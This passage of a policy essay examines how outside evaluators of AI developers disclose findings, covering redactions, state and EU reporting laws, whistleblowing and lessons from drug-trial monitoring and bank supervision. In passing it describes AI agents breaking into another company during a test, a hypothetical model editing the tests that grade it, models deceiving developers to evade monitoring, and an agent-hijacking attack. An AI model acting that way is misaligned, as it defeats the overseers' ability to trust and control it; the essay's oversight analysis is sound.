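They deserve great credit for saying so. Their concern was also reasonable, since a harsher report might have led other developers to investigate their next incident alone. But this kind of restraint is harder for readers to allow for than a redaction. They can see where a paragraph has been blacked out, but they can't tell that an adjective was softened or that a finding was moved from the first page to the fortieth. The authors could assure readers that no important facts were missing, but most readers of a 91-page report also rely heavily on its emphasis.

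The report was frank about problems, including how incomplete OpenAI's first sets of transcripts had been. The authors' restraint therefore seems to have affected how they presented their findings much more than which findings they included. Nobody outside can be sure without comparing the drafts. An independent person bound to secrecy could compare them and publish a short statement on whether the edits had changed the message.

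OpenAI also influenced what the public read by limiting the period the investigators could study. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's own 38-page report, published at the same time, covered the full two months of the agents' break-ins but in less depth. For most of those two months, the public had only the company's account, and the investigators had no findings for OpenAI to redact.

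### Describing what is missing

An evaluator that can't publish everything may still be able to publish the conditions it worked under: what it asked to see, what the developer refused or redacted, and how this affected the conclusions. This is a form of meta-transparency, or openness about the limits on one's openness, and Apollo considers the right to it essential.

Evaluators have not always had this right. The contract terms OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to keep the agreement itself confidential, so an evaluator who thought the terms too strict could not have quoted them without permission. In their summer pilot on OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary. CNA reported that they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

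A note about redactions is most useful when it separates minor redactions from material ones, which remove information readers would need to judge a conclusion. The name of an internal server is rarely material, but the number of times a safeguard failed usually is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each omission, which is tolerable only when the omissions are minor.

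Anthropic redacted clearly material content from METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR told readers that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted".

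Readers learn from that sentence that METR had more evidence than it could show, but it doesn't help them decide whether METR was right. thezvi already expected such a result and changed his views only slightly. A reader who doubted the result would have had no analysis of bottlenecks to examine, and so would have had to decide how much to trust METR.

### One finding in four versions

The invented case illustrates how redaction affects a single finding. Suppose the evaluator has found the 400 transcripts and the engineer has explained the cause, but the developer has already announced that the training run produced no serious misbehaviour.

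| Version | What the public reads | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| In full | "In 400 of 2 million training transcripts, the model edited the tests that graded its code. The grading program used a folder that the model could change. The developer locked the folder, but the finished model still altered a grading file in 3 of our 500 tasks. Training rewarded cheating, and the repair did not fully remove it." | The problem was rare and had a known cause, but some of it remains. The developer's announcement was misleading. |
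| Evidence redacted | "Training rewarded cheating, and the repair did not fully remove it." | The evaluator believes there is a problem. It could be rare or common, and the evidence could be weak or strong. |
| Evidence redacted, with a note | The same two claims, and: "The developer redacted how often this happened and why. This is material, because readers cannot judge the problem's seriousness without it." | The evaluator has important evidence that the developer did not want to publish. |
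| Withheld entirely | "We assessed the developer's last training run in August." | An assessment took place. |

Readers of the full version can disagree with it. They might argue that the three failures in the finished model had a different cause, and suggest how to check. When the evidence is redacted, they can only decide whether to believe the evaluator, and they may wrongly assume that the evaluator had nothing more to offer. The note corrects this mistake and gives journalists and customers something specific to ask the developer about, but they still can't tell from it whether 400 transcripts were involved or 400,000. Readers of the last version see no challenge to the developer's announcement, and the evaluator's visit may even make it seem more credible to them.

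The developer could protect its secrets with a much smaller redaction. A rival might benefit from knowing how the grading program handles files, but probably not from knowing the number 400. If the developer removed only the sentence about the folder, readers would still know how common the cheating was and that the repair had not fully worked. Where an exact figure is sensitive, the evaluator could give a range instead, such as "fewer than one transcript in 1,000".

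### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, set out four levels of public disclosure:

1. The public learns nothing, not even that an assessment took place.
2. The evaluator names the developer and gives the purpose and dates of the assessment, but no findings.
3. A summary report gives the main findings, the access the evaluator had, the limits of the work and any recommendations.
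4. A detailed report adds the methods, the evidence and the reasoning.

The first two levels carry the least risk for developers, which might persuade more of them to take part. But neither creates public pressure to fix anything, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement could give people a false sense of security. A summary is quicker to prepare than a detailed report and exposes less, but evaluators and developers may argue over what belongs in it. For example, a developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, even if it revealed an important weakness.

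Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have a limited time to correct errors and ask for redactions, and would then publish which recommendations it planned to follow. OpenAI did something similar when outsiders reviewed its testing of the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. It recorded which of their suggestions it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest.

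Their main rule for redactions allows a developer to remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Amodei has proposed a similar limit, with exceptions for information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party.

Unfavourable findings are often commercially sensitive too, because customers may leave when they read them. This makes the rule difficult to apply, but one test is whether the developer would have redacted the same kind of information if it had been good news. A company that advertises that its monitors catch 98 per cent of attacks can't reasonably call the catch rate a trade secret when an evaluator finds that it is 61 per cent.

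Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might attract developers who would otherwise refuse to take part. The clause would in effect restore developers' power to approve what is published, but readers could draw some conclusions from how a developer used it.

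Suppose 20 in every 100 assessments find a serious fault. Developers block 15 of those 20 reports, and also block 8 of the other 80 for legitimate reasons. A reader who sees only a statement of a blocked assessment's purpose and dates should then put the chance of a serious fault at 15 in 23, or about 65 per cent. If no evaluator ever published findings, the same statement would leave the chance at 20 per cent.

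Readers would not know these rates, but they would have good reason to be suspicious of a developer that could have published a report and chose not to. This works only if the developer has to disclose that each assessment took place. Otherwise, nobody outside would know there was a report to ask for.

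## What do boards and regulators see that the public does not?

Boards can receive an evaluator's full findings, but regulators mostly receive summaries that developers write about themselves. California and Illinois law also gives evaluators no clear right to share their evidence with a regulator without the developer's consent.

### What the board receives

When Transluce finishes its pilot at OpenAI, its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The findings should include what Transluce learns about internal-only models, which its public report cannot cover. In the earlier example, a deception test worked far worse on an internal model than on a released one. The committee would read both results and could tell managers to stop relying on the test, while OpenAI's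 rivals would learn nothing about the internal model.

The committee, which Transluce describes as independent, is fairly independent of OpenAI's managers because it belongs to the board that oversees them, but much less so of the company. The Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so delaying a release could cost it money. A board may also have less power in practice than on paper, as OpenAI's board discovered when it tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Charnock and colleagues say that the value of such a body depends on its independence and its authority to compel action. Outsiders will find both hard to judge here, since the terms Transluce published don't require the committee to reply to the findings or to say publicly what it did about them.

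Charnock and colleagues describe three steps for escalating a dispute or serious finding. Evaluators would first go to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to a government. METR seems to have had no such procedure during its three weeks at Anthropic. In its public report, METR doesn't say what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix a fault. In practice, Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left the calls of some of its AI agents unmonitored.

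This informal approach works when the developer agrees that a fault is serious and can fix it easily. It is less likely to work if the repair would delay a release. The senior employee may then have reasons to play down the finding, or may lack the influence to get anything done. Evaluators who can go past that person to the board have a second chance to get the fault fixed. But if they leave the company, they may not find out whether anyone acted until their next visit. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and if the larger assessment planned for early 2027 does not happen, Transluce might never find out.

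California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also gives directors access to employees' warnings. It requires large developers to let staff who manage the most serious risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. Developers must show these reports and their responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not show a report to anyone accused in it. A director could compare an evaluator's findings with these reports, which the evaluator might never see.

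### What developers must file with governments

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315). New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

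Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish information, with the EU AI Act, which requires them to disclose similar information directly to regulators. Under Article 53 of the Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk.

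The table leaves out some smaller filings. A dash means that the accounts of New York's law cited here give no detail on that point.

| Law | What the government receives | When | What the public can read | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets; incidents within 15 days | The developer's safety framework; a transparency report for each new model | Filings are exempt from public records requests |
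| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to; incidents within 72 hours; audits yearly from 2028 | The same as in California, plus a summary of the audit and the redacted report | Filings are exempt from freedom of information requests |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports | Within 72 hours | The same framework and transparency report as in California | — |
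| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation; model reports from signatories; reports of serious incidents | Documentation on request; model reports by the time of release; incidents without undue delay | Under the Code, summaries where these help to manage risk | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the 72-hour limit in Illinois and New York is much shorter than California's. In California and Illinois, the developer must also warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

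However, few incidents would count. The laws of California and Illinois define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways.
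3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to classify. None of the accounts mentions deaths or injuries, so the fourth type is the most likely to apply. That type excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, but nobody had designed the test to make them attack another company, so whether the exclusion applies is arguable. The altered grading files in the invented case would almost certainly not count, so the developer would have no incident to report.

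### Summaries of risk from internal use

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, which may never be released to the public. These summaries are confidential, and the Office must restrict access to staff who have a specific need to know.

An earlier version of the bill would have made this information public. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for members of the state Assembly, records that amendments replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries. The Act requires only a summary, although lawmakers could have asked for more detail once rivals could no longer read it. Developers already have to publish summaries of the risks from models they release, so the Office learns about more models than the public does, but not necessarily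 more about each one.

The Office also has few duties once a summary arrives. It must review incident reports from developers, but the Act does not require it to review their summaries of internal risk. The Office may pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the provision allowing this does not mention the summaries. From 2027 it must also send the legislature an annual report, which has to cover only incidents.

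Suppose the developer in the invented case uses its new model internally to write code. Its risk team considers whether the model could escape the company's control, concludes that this is unlikely, and sends the state a two-page summary. The team is honest, but it does not know about the 400 transcripts or the engineer who repaired the tasks. An official who doubted the summary would need to see the transcripts or meet the engineer, and the Act gives the Office no express power to demand either.

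The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the money. The rule wouldn't help in the invented case, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

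The EU's AI Office is in a better position because Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model itself in some circumstances and request access to do so, including to source code. Companies that sign the Code must also have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. But under the Code, those evaluators get only "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that this can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match current best practice to black-box access with minimal information. A report to the AI Office could therefore rest on fairly shallow outside testing.

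### The Illinois audit

Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The auditor will check whether each developer follows the Act's rules on safety frameworks and reporting, and will assess its internal controls, but doesn't have to test any models.

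Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and by restricting note-taking.

The state may see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still make the redactions the Act permits. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

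Suppose an auditor finds that a company used a powerful model internally for two months before completing the risk assessment that its own framework requires. The company redacts the dates and the model's name as trade secrets. It has to describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets. The attorney general would learn that the company had departed from its framework, but would have to decide whether to investigate without knowing whether the delay lasted two days or two months.

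This is a strange result, since the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom of information requests if the state comes to hold them. Its drafters presumably expected this to happen sometimes, perhaps through an investigation. But ordinarily, regulators see no more of the audit than the public does. The legislature could fix this by requiring the auditor to send the full report directly to the state.

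### Voluntary tests by government institutes

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are not regulators, but they test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements and have seen far more of its systems than these laws require a developer to show anyone in government.

OpenAI says that from May 2025 it gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on such misuse, so that the institute could test the safeguards. The institute could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor users for signs of misuse. OpenAI switched off some protections, and its system for banning accounts, so that the testers could attack one part at a time.

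The two sides met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, getting past all the safeguards required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why such findings should first be shared privately. CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. It first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then got around those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day after CAISI reported it. If CAISI had published its method first, criminals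 could have used it before the fix.

OpenAI could safely describe the attack afterwards, but it chose what to include. It reports the UK institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. It doesn't list the vulnerabilities or say whether it fixed them all.

The institutes also publish some of their own work. The UK institute's studies of sabotage and sandbagging, described earlier, gave methods and results in enough detail for other researchers to criticise them. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of openly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An institute can test such a model and write about it without the developer's permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and a developer that disliked a report could withhold its next model.

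Classified tests hide information from the developer as well as the public. A government might classify a set of questions about nuclear weapons because a hostile state would learn from the questions alone which problems matter. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 such questions correctly. Officials with security clearance know which steps it can explain, but the company may learn only that the result is worrying. Its engineers then have to build a filter without knowing which answers to block. Officials could give them an unclassified list of topics to avoid.

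Outsiders may not hear that a classified test took place, and they can't check its questions for errors. FrontierMath was much less secret, yet its errors remained for more than a year. A government that relies on classified tests should therefore have a second group of cleared experts review them, preferably people who did not write the questions.

### What each side gains

Confidential reporting lets developers disclose a weakness without helping rivals or attackers. If a company's monitors miss one in five of its agents' risky actions, announcing this before fixing the monitors would be reckless, but the company could tell a regulator at once. California's lawmakers gave a similar reason for exempting filings from public records requests, saying that disclosure might threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

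Regulators gain evidence about models the public has never heard of. They can also compare companies, which an evaluator inside one company cannot do. For example, a regulator might notice that four companies had found the same flaw in their monitoring software and ask a fifth whether it had checked for it. A regulator could also compare a developer's confidential filings with its public statements and investigate any mismatch.

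To do this well, regulators need people who understand AI. California and Illinois send the filings to emergency agencies, and New York's new oversight office is part of its Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. None of these is an obvious place for experts on training runs to work. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, which should help it hire some, but California's Act has no such fee.

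The number of summaries is probably manageable. If five companies each filed one every quarter, a state would receive 20 a year. If each took an expert five weeks to review, the work would take 100 weeks, or about two full-time staff. But those experts would have little to compare the summaries with unless developers also supplied the assessments behind them, so more staff would help most in a state that could also demand evidence. New York's office can make rules, so it may be able to ask for more than a summary without a new law.

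California's SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, even if developers would then report nothing to the state. Companies would avoid filing the same report twice, but California would depend on federal officials to pass on anything important.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether a regulator has used its evidence well. California's annual report on incidents must be anonymised and aggregated. If it listed three incidents, readers could not tell whether three companies had one each or a single company had all three, which would be much more worrying. People may also assume that a regulator with secret evidence has examined it, and so trust a developer more than they should.

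Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. A state could publish how many summaries it received, how many it questioned and how often a developer changed its practices as a result. None of these numbers would help a competitor or an attacker. If the state questioned no summaries year after year, the public would know that nobody was checking them.

### Can evaluators go to a regulator on their own?

Evaluators who gave information to a regulator would in most cases be taking a legal risk. The contract is usually the most important factor, and Transluce's published terms include no provision for reporting to a regulator, and none that allows or requires the Safety and Security Committee to pass anything on to a government.

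State law protects some of the developer's employees better than it protects evaluators. In California, developers may not stop staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from making certain reports to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. To be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Illinois has a similar rule. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower laws.

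An earlier version of California's bill also covered contractors, who might have included some evaluators, but lawmakers removed them, according to the Assembly analysis. An employee could therefore have a legal right to tell the attorney general about a fault that an evaluator had found, while the evaluator risked a lawsuit for reporting it.

Evaluators can still report a critical safety incident through the channel open to any member of the public. But the definition of an incident excludes most of what evaluators find, and the state is allowed but not required to review reports from the public. SB 53 also does not stop a developer from suing an evaluator who broke a confidentiality agreement to make such a report.

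The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Under SB 53, a large developer violates the law if it breaks its own published safety framework, so an evaluator who reports evidence of this might be protected. But the protection does not clearly cover breach of contract claims, and the developer could still refuse to invite the evaluator back. EU law may be more generous. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements, and the directive also covers people who work for a company's contractors.

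Charnock and colleagues want agreements to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, with protection against retaliation and exceptions to confidentiality. They point out that retaliation could come from the evaluator's own organisation, which may want to keep the developer's goodwill. They also describe a formal route for reporting the most serious unresolved cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety, to a government body. The report would be largely unredacted, and the agreement would specify in advance which cases qualify, who receives the report and what the evaluator must still leave out.

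They accept that this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, since developers might refuse to host evaluators who could report them. That worry is reasonable for a first pilot, but it is weaker if the law requires outside assessment, as Illinois law will from 2028, because a developer could no longer avoid the risk by declining to take part. Its trade secrets would also be safer with an official bound to secrecy than in a public report.

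A limited right to report to the regulator would address most of the remaining objections. An evaluator who found a serious danger might first have to tell the board and give it, say, 14 days to respond, or less if people were in immediate danger. If the board did nothing, the evaluator could send the evidence to the regulator without consent. The developer would have time to correct a misunderstanding, and the board would know that it could not just wait for the evaluators to leave.

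## How have separate open and confidential tracks worked in other fields?

Drug trials have separated open and confidential information for decades, and the arrangement mostly seems to work. Banking has a worse record. British auditors and supervisors could talk confidentially but rarely did before the 2008 crisis, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 confidential findings unresolved.

### How a data monitoring committee works

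In a typical large drug trial, a computer randomly assigns patients to a new drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. Someone has to check during the trial that the drug isn't killing people. The sponsor, usually the drug's maker, is a poor choice for this because it might change the trial to suit the results so far. Many sponsors therefore appoint a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts who review the results as they accumulate. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees in 1967.

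The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug. Its *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) sets out how these committees should operate. A committee can have as few as three members, mostly doctors, with at least one statistician. Members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their fee, and should not be treating patients in the trial. People with strong views about the drug are also a poor choice. A written charter, ideally agreed before the trial starts, specifies who attends which session and who sees which data.

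| | Open track | Closed track |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Pooled data on all patients, such as recruitment, dropouts and late records | Benefits and side effects in each treatment group |
| Who attends the session | The committee, the sponsor, investigators and sometimes FDA staff | The committee and the statistician who prepared the analysis |
| Who may read the report | The sponsor, which can pass it on | The committee only, until the trial ends |

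Suppose 94 patients in a trial have had a heart attack or stroke. The sponsor can learn this total in the open session and judge whether enough events will occur to answer the trial's question. It can't tell whether the two groups had 47 events each or one had 59 and the other 35. The committee sees the split in the closed session and can then meet the sponsor again to recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision. If the committee wants no changes, its written report can be a single sentence.

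### Why the sponsor stays out

A sponsor that hasn't seen the results for each treatment group is freer to change the trial. For example, if doctors develop a better test for the disease halfway through, the sponsor can change how the trial measures success without anyone suspecting that it chose the measure that favored its drug. The FDA warns that if the sponsor has seen the results, the resulting bias can't be measured or corrected. Even one employee who knows the results might reveal them through a facial expression.

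When the sponsor is absent from the closed session, the committee may miss something the sponsor's staff know, such as that some of the data are unreliable. The FDA suggests hearing from the staff in the open session and choosing committee members who know the drug and the disease well. If a sponsor insists on attending the closed session, the FDA recommends that the committee also be able to meet alone.

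Choosing a statistician to analyse the confidential results involves a similar trade-off. The trial's main statistician knows it best, but may also advise on changes to its design, and after seeing the results would know which changes favoured the drug. The FDA therefore thinks an outside statistician may protect the trial best, but acknowledges that a contractor paid by the sponsor can also face pressure and that using the main statistician has mostly worked well.

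### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial tested Contrave, a weight-loss drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion. The drug had slightly raised patients' blood pressure and heart rate in earlier trials, so the FDA required its maker, Orexigen, to study the drug's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. The trial's leaders, Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, randomly assigned 8,910 patients to the drug or a placebo, in almost equal groups. They reported the results in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Overweight and Obese* (2016).

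The main measure was the hazard ratio, roughly the rate of these events among patients on the drug divided by the rate among those on placebo. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. To win approval, Orexigen had to rule out a ratio of 2, a doubling of risk, after about a quarter of the planned 378 events. The full trial would then have to rule out a ratio of 1.4.

A few people at Orexigen therefore had to see the 25 per cent results to apply for approval while the trial continued. They were supposed to have no part in running the trial, and the company's business leaders were not supposed to see the results. The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014, but found that far more people inside and outside the company knew the results than the application required. The agency decided that LIGHT could no longer be used to rule out a ratio of 1.4, though it encouraged Orexigen to finish the trial.

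In March 2015, Orexigen made the results public through a patent and a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The patent claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk, based on a 41 per cent reduction in the early data. The company's shares rose 32 per cent, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). The filing appeared on 3 March, the same day that the trial's 50 per cent analysis was completed, and in that analysis most of the apparent benefit had gone.

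| Analysis | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.90 (95 per cent) |
| 50 per cent | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.57 to 1.34 (99.7 per cent) |
| End of trial, 64 per cent | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.38 (99.7 per cent) |

Between the first two analyses, patients on the drug had 55 events and those on placebo had 43. The Cleveland Clinic, which led the trial, cited this reversal as a reason to keep interim results confidential, in a statement reproduced in Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* (2015).

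The early result had a 95 per cent interval that excluded 1, the value for no effect, but it would not have met the stricter standard the trial used at the halfway point. Checking results repeatedly increases the risk of being misled by chance, so the trial used a 99.7 per cent interval at that point. For the early data, that interval would be about 0.31 to 1.11, which includes 1. The largest difference, in deaths from cardiovascular disease (19 on placebo and 5 on the drug), was also doubtful because Nissen and colleagues found that nearly all of it came from patients who had stopped taking their pills.

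The trial's steering committee recommended ending it on 12 May 2015. Orexigen and Takeda, which had taken over as sponsor, agreed. The committee also published the 50 per cent results to correct the impression that the drug protected the heart, and Orexigen's shares fell 14 per cent, according to BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015). Steven Nissen, who chaired the committee, said it had not wanted to stop but had no choice, according to TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*.

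LIGHT had ruled out a doubling of risk, but not a 40 per cent increase. The upper end of its final confidence interval was 1.38, just under the limit of 1.4, but the trial's design didn't allow it to pass that test early. A new trial would take at least three or four years.

This is good evidence that partial results can mislead people even when every number is correct, but weaker evidence that the leak spoiled the rest of the data. The steering committee judged that the leak had compromised the trial, but Nissen and colleagues don't report that patients or doctors behaved differently afterwards. Secrecy was also fairly safe for the patients in LIGHT, because the monitoring committee could see the results and recommend stopping the trial if the drug proved harmful.

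### Should the committee know which group is which?

Some people argue that the committee itself should see the groups labeled only "Group A" and "Group B". Members who don't know which group received the drug may judge the results more objectively, and a lost report would reveal less.

The FDA recommends against this, mainly because a committee that sees only the letters can't tell which decision the numbers support. Suppose Group A has had 40 heart attacks and Group B 25. If Group A is taking the drug, the committee may want to stop the trial to protect patients. If Group A is taking the placebo, the committee may want to continue until it is sure that the drug works, because stopping for benefit usually requires more evidence than stopping for harm.

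Side effects can also reveal which group is taking the drug. In the LIGHT trial, 14.2 per cent of patients on the drug stopped taking it because of stomach and bowel problems, compared with 1.9 per cent on placebo. To hide the groups' identities, a statistician would have to label the groups differently in the data on side effects and the data on benefits. The committee could then no longer weigh the drug's risks against its benefits, which the FDA considers the committee's most critical responsibility.

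A common compromise is to label the treatment groups "A" and "B" in the reports and give committee members the key separately. This guards against accidental disclosure, but it doesn't make the reports safe for the sponsor to read. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of earlier guidance, treats results by group as unblinded even when the groups are labeled only by letter. The question is still debated, and RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (2024) lists blinding among the subjects of comments on the draft.

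The FDA's position seems right for people who must decide whether a trial continues, but the argument for masking is stronger for those who only classify what happened. In many trials, a separate panel decides whether a patient's chest pain was really a heart attack, typically without knowing which treatment the patient received. AI evaluators could divide their work in the same way, much as in sequential unmasking. One person could label what a model did in each transcript without knowing which version produced it, and a colleague who knew the version could decide what to do about it.

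### Meetings between auditors and bank supervisors

A bank's auditor checks its accounts on behalf of shareholders, while its supervisor, a public authority, checks that it is run safely. Each may know something the other needs. They can meet without the bank or with its managers or directors present.

Suppose an auditor thinks a bank has valued its mortgages at the optimistic end of what the rules allow. In a three-way meeting with the supervisor, the bank can explain its method and correct any misunderstanding. In a two-way meeting without the bank, the auditor can tell the supervisor that the bank's managers resisted every lower figure. The supervisor might reply that two other banks value similar loans at 10 per cent less, which it couldn't say in front of their competitor.

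British law made it easier for bank auditors to share information with regulators than it is for AI evaluators. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, auditors who gave the regulator relevant information in good faith did not breach their duty of confidentiality to the bank. They also had a duty to report some serious problems.

In its 2011 report on auditors, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee found that auditors and bank supervisors had rarely met in the years before the 2008 crisis. It called this a "dereliction of duty" by both. Regular meetings had been normal when the Bank of England supervised banks, but became much less common after the Financial Services Authority took over. The committee wanted the law to require regular confidential talks between auditors and supervisors.

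It's hard to know how much it would have helped to meet more often. Auditors had approved the accounts of banks that soon needed rescuing, so some may have had no worries to share. But the inquiry is good evidence that a legal right to talk is not enough. If meetings happen only when someone asks for one, the request can look like an accusation, and busy people may put off asking.

### Silicon Valley Bank

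Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023 it announced that it had sold some bonds at a loss and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank failed the day after that.

The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own work that April. The review found that when the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices of weaknesses that a bank must fix. Similar banks had about a third as many. US rules generally forbid banks to disclose these findings, so investors and depositors could see in the bank's public accounts that the bonds were losing value, but not that supervisors had criticised how the bank managed its risks.

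Supervisors had therefore found many of the bank's weaknesses through the confidential track. But according to the review, they didn't fully appreciate how serious these weaknesses were, and did too little to make the bank fix them quickly. In 2021, for example, they identified problems in how the bank planned for a cash shortage. In 2022 they began preparing a formal agreement that would have required improvements, but they had not completed it when the bank failed.

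The argument for keeping such findings secret is strong, because depositors who read that their bank has a weak plan for a cash shortage may withdraw their money and cause one. But secrecy also removed a source of pressure. If investors had known that a bank had three times the usual number of open findings, some would probably have asked its managers why. Publication could have caused an earlier run, or led the bank to fix its problems in time. The review doesn't establish which was more likely.

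### What AI evaluators can borrow from trials

Evaluators could copy the two sessions fairly easily. In the invented case, an open session could cover how many transcripts the training run produced, which logs were missing and what each file did. The evaluators would then discuss among themselves whether the three altered grading files were a sign of cheating, and ask the developer for more transcripts. Like the escorts who accompany nuclear inspectors, the developer would be present mostly for discussions it was unlikely to distort.

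However, a closed session would hide less in AI oversight than in a clinical trial. An independent statistician can keep a trial's results from the sponsor, whereas an AI developer usually holds all the records and can search them itself. The session would therefore hide only the evaluators' suspicions from the developer. The evaluators should also keep these secret for less time than in a trial, because the developer needs to know about a confirmed fault to fix it.

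A larger difference is that LIGHT's leaders knew before they began which events to count, how many they needed and which hazard ratios they had to rule out. Evaluators often don't know in advance what they are looking for, and one who planned only to count attempts to steal passwords would not have noticed a model editing its own tests.

The FDA faces a milder version of this problem, since nobody can list all of a drug's side effects before a trial. It handles this by showing the committee summaries of every kind of side effect in each group, including those nobody predicted. This works because the trial has a comparison group. For example, 40 heart attacks among people taking a diabetes drug might seem normal for such patients, but not if a placebo group of the same size had 25.

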